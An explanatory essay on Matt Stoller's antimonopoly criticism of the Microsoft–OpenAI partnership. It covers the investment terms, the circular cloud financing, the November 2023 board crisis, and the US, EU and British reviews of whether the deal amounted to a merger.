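# Matt Stoller's criticism of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

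## Who is Matt Stoller, and what did Microsoft and OpenAI agree to?

Between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and became its only supplier of cloud computing. One critic of the arrangement is Matt Stoller, an American writer on monopoly and research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that he and several colleagues founded in 2020 and that takes no corporate money. He also writes BIG, which had around 85,000 subscribers in 2023 and which he calls "a newsletter about the politics of monopoly and finance" in the issue *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*. He previously worked in Congress. The Project credits him in its staff biography with writing the legal provision that forced an outside audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending after the financial crisis.

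His book *Goliath* (2019) is a history of American economic policy. In Stoller's telling, the New Deal restrained the big banks and corporations and left room for independent farmers and shopkeepers, until economists of the Chicago School persuaded politicians to abandon that policy. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly found the book passionate and ill-focused, but it became a founding text of the antimonopoly movement, whose writers, lawyers and officials want antitrust law to limit corporate power as such. The Ink's *Trustbusting is as American as apple pie* places Stoller in that movement beside Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. The movement objects to how American courts and agencies have mostly applied antitrust law since about 1980, when they began to ask mainly whether consumers would pay more. A dominant company can keep its prices low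 and still squeeze its suppliers, shut out rivals or buy political influence. A price test is also of little use for judging a chatbot that most people use for free. Someone with Stoller's outlook will probably care less about what ChatGPT costs than about who owns and supplies the company behind it.

Merger review is a competition authority's examination of a deal in which one firm acquires all or part of another. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report certain large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department before closing them. This premerger notification lets officials object while the firms are still separate, which is much easier than splitting them up later. Many deals are exempt. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites an earlier study of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft,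 which counted 616 transactions over about a decade that the companies did not have to report. Of these, 94 were above the usual size threshold. Critics who call a partnership a de facto acquisition mean that it gives one firm practical control of another without a formal purchase, and so may never undergo merger review.

### The deal, 2019 to 2023

Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it in 2024 over its turn towards profit. Microsoft was also a defendant. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, CBS News reported. By then the case had made many internal documents public. Musk's side chose those exhibits, so the emails among them give a partial picture. The sums and the main contract terms are more reliable because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers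 set them out as undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders came to think that they could not raise enough from donors to pay for the computing they needed, and in March 2019 they created OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary with an unusual limit on investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board would control the subsidiary. Investors had to sign papers accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

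Microsoft invested four months later. It had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing since 2016, but in early 2018 its executives had shown little interest in doing more. They changed their minds largely because of Google. GeekWire, drawing on the court exhibits, describes a June 2019 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told chief executive Satya Nadella how worried he was about Google's lead in training AI models. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to build its own models, but Nadella and Scott preferred to back OpenAI.

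In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for a claim on OpenAI LP's profits and a second contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, which covered the technology. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI to train its models on. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would be the only cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the subsidiary. This is the exclusivity that critics object to. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. OpenAI (2019) presented the licensing as a way to cover its costs without becoming a product company. It spoke of licensing only its "pre-AGI" technology, meaning technology developed before artificial general intelligence, a system with expert ability in more fields than any one person could master.

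The announcements did not mention that investors had to approve some decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire cites, "Major Decisions," including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions by itself.

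The suspicion that Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI is nearly as old as the deal. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month, according to notes from a meeting, Microsoft executives worried about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" an unnamed entity. The judge presumably took it to be OpenAI. However, the phrase comes from someone's notes, and GeekWire reads it as executives discussing how the relationship looked to outsiders.

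Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, promised more supercomputing capacity and got wider rights to sell the resulting technology. The public did not hear of this round for almost two years. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more. It announced only a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", without giving the sum, and mentioned the 2021 round in passing (Microsoft, 2023). In the same announcement, it restated the exclusivity in broad terms. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, its products and the service through which other developers use its models. Microsoft would build the models into its own software and sell access to them through Azure. Businesses could still buy access directly from OpenAI, but that service also ran on Azure.

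Each round had its own cap, much lower than 100 times the investment:

| Round | Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The caps add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested. Microsoft was aiming for that return in early 2023, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The last cap, $60 billion, was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025 and would reach about $124 billion after four increases. In 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had pointed out that OpenAI's cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella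 about the $92 billion in court, Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero.

Press reports in 2023 usually put Microsoft's share at 49%. This was a share of the for-profit company's profits, up to the cap, and it gave Microsoft no votes on the board. In January 2025, FTC staff still knew of no public disclosure of exactly what Microsoft owned.

The nonprofit's board formally controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the for-profit "has always been governed and controlled by the nonprofit". Microsoft had no seat on that board, although Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, sat on it in his own right for several years, until March 2023. The board could hire and fire the chief executive without asking Microsoft. But it could not restructure or merge the company over Microsoft's objection, and it could not move its computing to another cloud provider. The claim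 of nonprofit control is formally accurate, but it leaves out most of what made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft.

### How the investment came back as revenue

Reed Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported that much of Microsoft's 2023 investment took the form of cloud computing, and that Microsoft was paying in instalments. The cloud computing portion is circular financing, in which an investment returns to the investor as payment for its own products.

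As a hypothetical example, suppose Microsoft invests $100 in OpenAI, $60 as Azure credits and $40 in cash. OpenAI uses the credits to train a model, and Azure counts $60 of sales. OpenAI then spends $25 of the cash on more Azure computing to run the model for its users, and the remaining $15 on salaries. Azure has sold $85 of computing to a customer that paid for it entirely with Microsoft's money, and Microsoft still holds a stake that it bought for $100. If the computing cost Microsoft $50 to provide, the stake really cost it $65, which is that $50 plus the $15 OpenAI spent on salaries.

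The FTC staff, who studied three such partnerships, called the practice "circular spending" and thought it might be one way for cloud companies to limit their potential losses. One company, which the staff did not name, had noted internally that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its AI partner failed. Another had said publicly that it negotiated its investment and its cloud contract separately. The staff were not convinced, because internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. Hood linked them at Microsoft in 2019, when she wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its stake.

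This picture has limits. The first $1 billion may have been cash. When people speculated in 2019 that it was mostly Azure services, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman replied that it was a cash investment (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Credits also cost a supplier little only if it has spare computers, and Microsoft had none. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so that every machine it gave OpenAI was one its own AI teams went without, GeekWire reported. The revenue also took time to arrive. In recorded testimony that the jury heard at the same trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion through the relationship (Quartz, 2026), which is still less than the $13 billion.

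The more important consequence for OpenAI was probably its dependence on Microsoft. OpenAI received its funding in instalments, partly as credits it could spend only on Microsoft's cloud, so it could not easily fall out with Microsoft.

### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Microsoft ran OpenAI. Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 or 15 minutes before Altman got the news.

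That view makes the next five days easier to explain. Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) pointed out that weekend that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of what it had promised, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI could stay in business without the rest. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and could have kept running the existing models by itself. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team, and the company extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026). Microsoft estimated that hiring them all would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later testified that this was not what he wanted, but that he feared losing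 them to competitors.

Meanwhile, Altman was negotiating his return and a new board, and asking Microsoft about the candidates. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella says that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board was free to ignore it. The messages partly support his account, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, but Summers still joined the board.

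OpenAI announced Altman's return late on November 21. Its new board consisted of Summers, software executive Bret Taylor, and Adam D'Angelo, the only remaining member of the board that had dismissed Altman. Groza recounts in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* that Microsoft then got a seat as a non-voting observer. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, when competition authorities in several countries were already looking into the partnership. A spokesperson said OpenAI would continue to give Microsoft information.

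## What has Stoller said about Microsoft's hold on OpenAI?

Politico published *5 questions for Matt Stoller* (Robertson, 2023), a condensed email interview, on December 15, 2023, just over three weeks after Altman's return. Stoller talked about AI, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not about the ties between the two companies. He mentioned Microsoft twice. He listed it among five big companies whose engineers, he said, spend most of their time getting permission and going to meetings, and he complained that it "can't even fix Outlook search" despite its pledges to lead in AI. He mentioned OpenAI once, as a small firm that had outdone Google.

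In the interview, Stoller stated principles from which one can cautiously infer how he would judge the partnership. He did not say that Microsoft had taken over OpenAI, although other critics were by then calling the partnership a de facto acquisition, and their argument fits his outlook well.

### AI as a business method

Stoller thought that AI was probably not overhyped but that the policy debate about it was. He called AI "a business method, not a product" and compared it to the wheel. Trains, toys and industrial machines all have wheels, but no country has a wheel regulator. Governments make rules for particular industries and apply general legal concepts such as fraud to all of them, and he would handle AI the same way. To understand AI in search, he suggested following the antitrust cases against Google, and for AI in health care, looking at what the insurer UnitedHealth Group does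 with its data. For large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, he pointed to "Nvidia's market power or cloud computing competition".

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which companies train AI models. A developer needs thousands of them, and one that cannot afford to buy them has to rent them from a cloud company. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker wrote in a December 2023 MIT Technology Review essay, reposted by AIPressRoom, that companies hoping to build such models therefore have little alternative to working with Microsoft, Google or Amazon. They took Altman's search for Saudi and Emirati money to fund a hardware rival to Nvidia as a sign that AI companies know this. Stoller also wrote about the chips in a BIG article, "Nvidia's Trillions: Why We Keep Hearing About AI". The article quoted Skanda Amarnath on AI's effects on the wider economy, according to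 *Nvidia's Trillions* (2025), a notice from Amarnath's own organisation, Employ America.

Under this approach, Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI would matter more than OpenAI's charter or its unusual board, because OpenAI could rent computers from only one company. This is an inference from what Stoller said about cloud competition in general.

Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), who thank Stoller among others for helpful conversations, made a more developed proposal along these lines. They suggest that familiar worries about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, may come partly from market structure. Their remedies include industrial policy, public alternatives to private services, and the law that governs networks, platforms and utilities. Such law can oblige a railway or a telephone company to serve all customers on fair terms, and could perhaps impose a similar duty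 on cloud companies. But the professors write about governing AI as a field, early in its development, while Stoller told Robertson that there is no "AI policy" and that people use the phrase to avoid the "grubby work" of studying each market.

The wheel comparison has a weakness, because a company can sell the same model to hospitals, banks and police forces. A fault in the model then appears in all of them, while each industry's regulator sees only its own part. Focusing on chips and cloud computing partly closes this gap, since it deals with the few companies that everyone else depends on. But it mainly affects who can build a model and on what terms, and does little about how the model behaves once a hospital is using it.

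### The $100 billion limit

When asked for an underrated big idea, Stoller named anti-monopoly laws. He argued that big companies "only deploy technology that doesn't disrupt their business", and that this was why Google invented AI but left OpenAI to deploy it. Google's researchers did invent the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but his claim is loose because Google had been using such models in its search engine for years. It had not offered the public a chatbot that might answer questions in place of the search page and its advertisements. Google may also have held back for fear of embarrassing mistakes, which is a somewhat different explanation, although a large and well-known company has more to fear from those too.

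Stoller proposed a drastic remedy in which the government would cap every corporation's stock market value at $100 billion. He added that even simple break-ups, such as separating YouTube from the rest of Google, would do a lot of good by freeing knowledge and research capacity that big companies leave unused.

Microsoft was worth more than $2.7 trillion at the time, so Stoller's $100 billion limit would have split it into more than 25 companies. The most Microsoft could earn from its OpenAI investment, $92 billion before the last cap began to rise, was nearly the value of the largest company he would allow. A firm worth $100 billion could hardly have promised $13 billion to a single start-up, so his proposal would in effect have prevented the partnership, at least in the form it took, without merger review.

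The limit might also have left OpenAI short of money. Groza reports that large technology companies provided two-thirds of the money AI start-ups raised in 2023, and she thinks they may be taking over the role of venture capitalists. Under the limit, that money would have had to come from a larger number of smaller investors, and Stoller did not discuss whether they would have provided it.

A size limit alone also would not regulate contracts. A company worth $95 billion could still tie a promising start-up to its cloud for years. It might even prefer this to buying the start-up, which could push it over the limit. A company can also outgrow the limit through success alone. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, less than a year after the interview, so Stoller's own example of a small firm would have exceeded the limit if it applied to private companies.

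### The argument that Microsoft had acquired OpenAI

People began to speak of an acquisition on November 20, 2023, the Monday after Altman's dismissal, when Nadella announced that Altman and his colleagues would join Microsoft. In The Spokesman-Review, Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the move a de facto acquisition "of a company in which it previously had a minority stake". In the same article, George Rakis, of the advocacy group NextGen Competition, warned that Microsoft could get OpenAI's intellectual property "with ZERO federal oversight". The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar point more admiringly in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, calling the weekend "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to the technology and would now get many of the people who knew how to use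 it, so one could say it had acquired OpenAI for nothing.

Two days later Altman was back at OpenAI and the mass hiring was off, so the acquisition these three had described never took place. Critics still used the idea, but now applied it to the partnership itself, and read the crisis as proof that Microsoft had had a hold on OpenAI all along. The law professor Eric Posner, in *The AI octopus*, argued in January 2024 that OpenAI's board controlled it only nominally, and that the episode's real significance was what it revealed about the relationship with Microsoft. Later that month Foxglove, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, published *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024), which urged the British competition authority to investigate. Foxglove thought the two companies had carefully structured the deal so that it would not look like a buyout.

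The antimonopoly movement was worried about big technology companies' role in AI before Altman's dismissal. Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), published two days earlier, accused the companies of "aggressively co-opting other actors" in AI. On the day of the dismissal, a group of advocates wrote to the heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division about these companies' investments in AI. Many of them wrote again on December 20, saying that the turmoil at OpenAI and Microsoft's new place on its board showed that things had got worse.

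These critics emphasised different things, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. Microsoft provided most of OpenAI's money and paid it in instalments.
2. OpenAI could train and run its models only on Azure.
3. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could have carried on without OpenAI.
4. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, and in November 2023 it did.
5. A company that holds another's money, computers, technology and staff in this way controls it in practice.
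6. Merger review exists to examine one company's gaining control of another.
7. Microsoft never notified the US authorities of a purchase, so the deal escaped the review it should have had.

In the interview, Stoller made the point about computing only in general terms, saying that competition among cloud companies affects who can build large language models. He did not mention Microsoft's money, its licence, its job offers or the missing notification. Open Markets Institute came much closer to making the whole argument in 2024, when it listed the 49% stake, the exclusive cloud contract, the observer's seat and the licence. It found the licence especially "remarkable" because the two firms were supposed to be competing to develop the same product.

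Most of the facts in the argument are solid, but it is harder to infer from them that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because each company depended on the other. Microsoft had built its AI products on OpenAI's models and was ready to pay heavily to keep the staff away from its competitors. A parent company does not usually have to bid for its subsidiary's employees. Foxglove wrote that Microsoft "forced" the board to take Altman back and then appointed an almost entirely new one. That goes further than the evidence, since Microsoft gave its opinion of the candidates but did not get its way on all of them. OpenAI's employees also put pressure on the board by threatening to leave, though Microsoft's job offer made those threats much easier to carry out.

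On Microsoft's account, the deal had not "escaped" the reporting rules, because they did not apply to it. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2023) that the investment did not amount to control under US law. The person also said that companies do not have to report acquisitions of entities that are not corporations, and counted the nonprofit OpenAI among these. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was only entitled to a share of its profits. Brad Smith contrasted this arrangement with Google's outright purchase of the AI company DeepMind.

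Foxglove suspects that someone designed the partnership to fall outside merger rules. OpenAI had already set up its capped-profit company when Microsoft invested in 2019, which counts somewhat against this. The suspicion is more plausible for terms that Microsoft negotiated for itself, such as a large share of the profits with no vote on the board. Groza doubts that partnerships of this kind were ever aimed at control. If she is right, Microsoft may have wanted the technology and a very large cloud customer, which control would have brought, and found that it could get both by contract.

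### Was OpenAI a small firm or a captured one?

In his interview, Stoller presents OpenAI as a success story for small companies. He says Google had the technology but held it back, and "a much smaller firm" brought it to the public. But if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, then ChatGPT came from what was effectively a subsidiary of one of the world's largest companies, and the example seems to show instead that big companies are good at releasing new technology.

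The exclusivity and Microsoft's power to block a merger both went back to 2019. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was still independent when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Microsoft got its hold only with the $10 billion it promised two months later.

Stoller's example and the critics' complaint can both be true if his claim is read as he worded it. He said that big companies deploy only technology that does not disrupt their business, which is narrower than saying that they deploy nothing new. A chatbot that answers questions threatened Google's income from search advertising. Microsoft had a much smaller search business to lose and earned money from Azure whenever someone used ChatGPT, so one would expect it to back OpenAI. Microsoft also left the inventing to a smaller organisation, which fits Stoller's low opinion of big companies. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons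 of the OpenAI Saga* calls this strategy "vertical outsourcing" and concludes that Microsoft came out of the crisis better placed than ever "to be calling the shots". OpenAI could decide what to build, while Microsoft supplied the computers and took much of the profit.

This reconciliation requires concessions from both sides, however. If OpenAI made its own decisions about research and products, then Microsoft had a hold on its supplies and corporate structure but did not run the company. Fortune (2023) lists the levels of control that British merger law recognises as material influence, de facto control and a majority of the votes. Microsoft's hold on OpenAI seems closer to material influence than to de facto control.

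Google's income from search explains its caution at least as well as its size does, which is a problem for Stoller's argument. A search company worth $80 billion would have had much the same reason to hold back a chatbot, and the $100 billion limit would not have applied to it. Stoller could reply that Microsoft's generosity had not yet faced a real test, which would come when OpenAI began to take its customers. By 2023 that was a realistic possibility, because the two companies were already selling access to the same models.

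## Was the partnership a merger in the eyes of the law?

A deal can break antitrust law even if the companies didn't have to notify the government before closing it, and it can make a market less competitive even if no merger law forbids it. Critics of the partnership sometimes conflated these issues and treated the missing notification as a sign of evasion. American notification rules are so narrow that a deal can fall outside them without any evasion.

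### Did Microsoft have to report the deal?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of voting shares and of assets. OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited partnership and later a limited liability company, so its investors held contractual rights to profits instead of ordinary shares. For years FTC officials treated such rights as neither shares nor assets. A company had to report buying all of a partnership, but not 99% of it. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) changed this rule. Since then a buyer has had to report a large enough deal if it gains control, defined as a right to at least 50% of the entity's profits, or of its assets on dissolution. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, gives the same test.

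One of the official examples is very close to the deal the press described. A company puts a factory worth $102 million into a new partnership and takes 51%, while its partner puts in $98 million in cash and takes 49%. The cash investor does not gain control, so it does not have to file. The same would be true if it had put in a hundred times as much cash, which is roughly what Microsoft promised in 2023. An FTC official told an enquirer that without control "there is no filing, regardless of the size of the transaction" (Shaffer (2022), in *Acquisition of interest in non-corporate entity which would not confer control*).

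OpenAI's legal form made a large difference. A company that buys voting shares in a corporation may have to file long before it owns half of them, because the requirement depends mainly on the shares' value. If OpenAI had been an ordinary corporation, a $10 billion purchase of voting shares would almost certainly have required a filing.

For a nonprofit corporation, control means the power to choose at least half of the directors. Microsoft never had that power. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint one director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

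So Microsoft's position was sound if its share really was 49%. Companies must report acquiring a non-corporate entity when they gain control of it, so the anonymous source who told Fortune that they need not report such acquisitions put it too broadly.

Microsoft's stake may have counted as more than 49%. According to press reports in January 2023, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. When a profit share varies with future events, the FTC looks at the investor's right to assets on dissolution. If that varies too, it applies the contract's formula as though the entity were dissolving on the day of the deal. If OpenAI's contract divided assets on the same scale as profits, and $8 billion would have remained after its debts, Microsoft would have received $6 billion, or 75%, which is control in the legal sense.

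Microsoft would then have needed an exemption. One covers investors who have control only until they have earned an agreed return, but they must contribute nothing except cash, and their purpose must be to provide financing. Microsoft reportedly paid partly in cloud computing. The public does not know how the contract divided OpenAI's assets, so nobody outside the companies can say whether this problem ever arose.

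When the FTC was drafting the rules, some lawyers asked it to look at who runs an entity instead of who profits from it. The FTC considered the idea at length but refused, because partnerships and similar entities are managed in such varied ways that it thought the test unworkable. Officials applying the profit test therefore ignore the facts that critics of the partnership emphasise. A company with a 49% profit share does not have to file even if it supplies all of another's computers, licenses its technology and can veto its mergers, whereas an investor with 51% has to file even if it has no say in anything.

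Shaffer added that companies may not structure a deal to avoid filing. Foxglove suspects that somebody designed the partnership to fall outside merger rules, and in the United States that argument would have to rest on this prohibition. A profit share one point below the threshold is certainly a reason to ask whether the companies were avoiding a filing, but a prosecutor would have to show why they chose that figure.

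### Could the government have challenged it anyway?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another's stock or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The law sets no 50% threshold. The government can sue whether or not the companies had to report the deal to it in advance, even years after the deal closed.

The best-known example is the Supreme Court's 1957 ruling on du Pont, a chemical company that had bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. Du Pont also sold General Motors paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, three decades after the purchase. The Court ruled by four votes to two that du Pont had broken Section 7, because its shareholding had helped it to win and keep much of General Motors' business at the expense of other suppliers. The government did not have to prove that du Pont controlled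 General Motors or had meant to shut anyone out. The Court accepted that the executives of both companies had acted honourably.

Like du Pont, Microsoft invested in a company to which it also sold an essential supply. Microsoft's investment was arguably tied more directly to its sales, since OpenAI promised its business to Azure by contract, while the Court had to infer du Pont's advantage from the history of its sales. But du Pont could vote its shares, whereas Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. General Motors also made about half of all American cars, so a paint maker that could not sell to it lost a large part of the market. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory that Amazon and Google could easily do without as a customer, but that was much less true by 2023. Because the Court judged the likely effects as of the time of the lawsuit, a case against Microsoft would have become stronger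 as OpenAI grew.

A prosecutor would also have had difficulty applying Section 7, because it covers stock and assets, and a right to profits from a limited liability company is not obviously either. Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology might have been easier to present as an asset.

Microsoft could have argued that it was a passive investor, since Section 7 exempts a company that buys stock solely as an investment and does not use it to reduce competition. Microsoft's lack of a board vote supports that argument, but little else does. It negotiated the right to be OpenAI's only cloud supplier and could block major decisions. The CMA also found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. In the du Pont case, the Court said that even a company that bought stock solely as an investment could be sued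 once it used the stock to lessen competition.

### What the European and British authorities decided

In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under EU merger rules. In June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission kept asking about the partnership's exclusivity, which it can examine under the ordinary rules on anticompetitive agreements without finding that an acquisition took place.

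British law reaches further, because the CMA can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, such as the ability to veto its plans. It can also review a later increase to de facto control, which requires the ability to determine those plans. According to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA invited comments on December 8, 2023, and announced its decision on March 5, 2025. It began the inquiry because Microsoft's part in Altman's return suggested that Microsoft might have gained de facto control.

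The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Material influence would have been enough for a merger review, but the CMA was too late. It believed Microsoft had acquired this influence with its first investment in 2019, and British law generally allows four months after a deal is completed or the important facts become known. In 2019 the CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating, since the industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreement. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had its influence since 2019.

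This history gives stronger support to the complaint that the partnership escaped review than anything in the American notification rules. Britain's CMA had the power to examine the deal but did not use it, first while OpenAI was small and again when Microsoft's influence was no longer new. But the history fits poorly with the suspicion of concealment, because Microsoft itself had told the CMA about the 2023 agreement.

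The published decision omits many details at the companies' request but still includes some of the evidence of influence. Dependence on Azure had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's publicly sold service instead.

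OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. The company first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, even though Microsoft admitted to material influence. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote again about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The later account is more detailed, but by then OpenAI was planning to restructure and had a reason to want Microsoft's rights reduced. The CMA had also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

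There was also strong evidence against control. OpenAI decided which models to develop. In August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses, aimed directly at Microsoft's customers, and it later made an agreement with Apple. In October 2024 it became less dependent on Microsoft's money by raising $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. As for November 2023, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part.

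The decision relied particularly on changes the companies had announced only weeks earlier, in January 2025, which loosened the exclusivity. The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and did not decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI for some of the previous year, when OpenAI had no other supplier.

Critics suspected political pressure because the formal inquiry had lasted a single day and the British government was pressing its regulators to help economic growth. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that Rosa Curling of Foxglove called the outcome a sign that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister "to defang our competition regulator". The single day is weak evidence of political pressure, because the CMA had been demanding documents and answers since December 2023 and opened the formal inquiry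 only when it was ready to decide. The delay before the inquiry may have mattered more, since it gave the companies time to change the terms.

### What the FTC learned

In the United States, the FTC chose to study the partnership. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships. The staff report published a year later revealed more about how such partnerships work than any of the merger inquiries did. But the staff disguised most of the internal evidence, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding is about.

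Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending commitments at no less than $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. For OpenAI, the FTC staff could cite only "billions". The staff thought an AI company might accept a longer commitment than it otherwise would if the same deal also gave it investment and scarce computers. Other cloud companies would then have no chance to compete for its business.

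Even without such a contract, moving to another cloud is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A developer that has adapted its software to one cloud company's own chips has to rewrite part of that software before leaving.

The partnerships also gave cloud companies information that a supplier would not normally have. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. All three cloud companies were developing models that might compete with their partners', and one company's internal document described a risk of "cloning" partners' research.

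Other AI companies may have suffered from the shortage of computing power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve the growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and were unable to sign long contracts. The partnerships probably made this worse by committing large amounts of computing power to a few developers, but chips were scarce everywhere that year.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they treated the effect on competition as outside the scope of their study. Khan, still the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the press release, where she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

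Her Republican colleague Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded her as chair days later, voted to publish the report but objected to its discussion of possible harms. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to ensure that big technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats" (Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). This concern is close to the critics' own. The FTC had also opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. According to press reports in March 2025, the investigation was continuing under Ferguson.

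### Did the partnership reduce competition?

Microsoft's defence is that the partnership increased competition. When the British inquiry closed, the company said that its work with OpenAI and the way the relationship was evolving "promote competition, innovation", and responsible AI development, TechRadar reported. OpenAI lacked Google's advantages. Google designs its own AI chips, owns the data centres that hold them, bought DeepMind in 2014, and can put a new model in front of everyone who uses its search engine. With Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI built a product that forced Google to respond. On this view, the deal added a strong competitor to a market that Google might otherwise have led alone.

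The CMA accepted part of this reasoning. It wrote that partnerships can give developers access to scarce resources and bring their models to market faster. But it also worried that Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models from its rivals in cloud computing or office software. It never decided whether either had happened, and it stated that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean there were no competition concerns.

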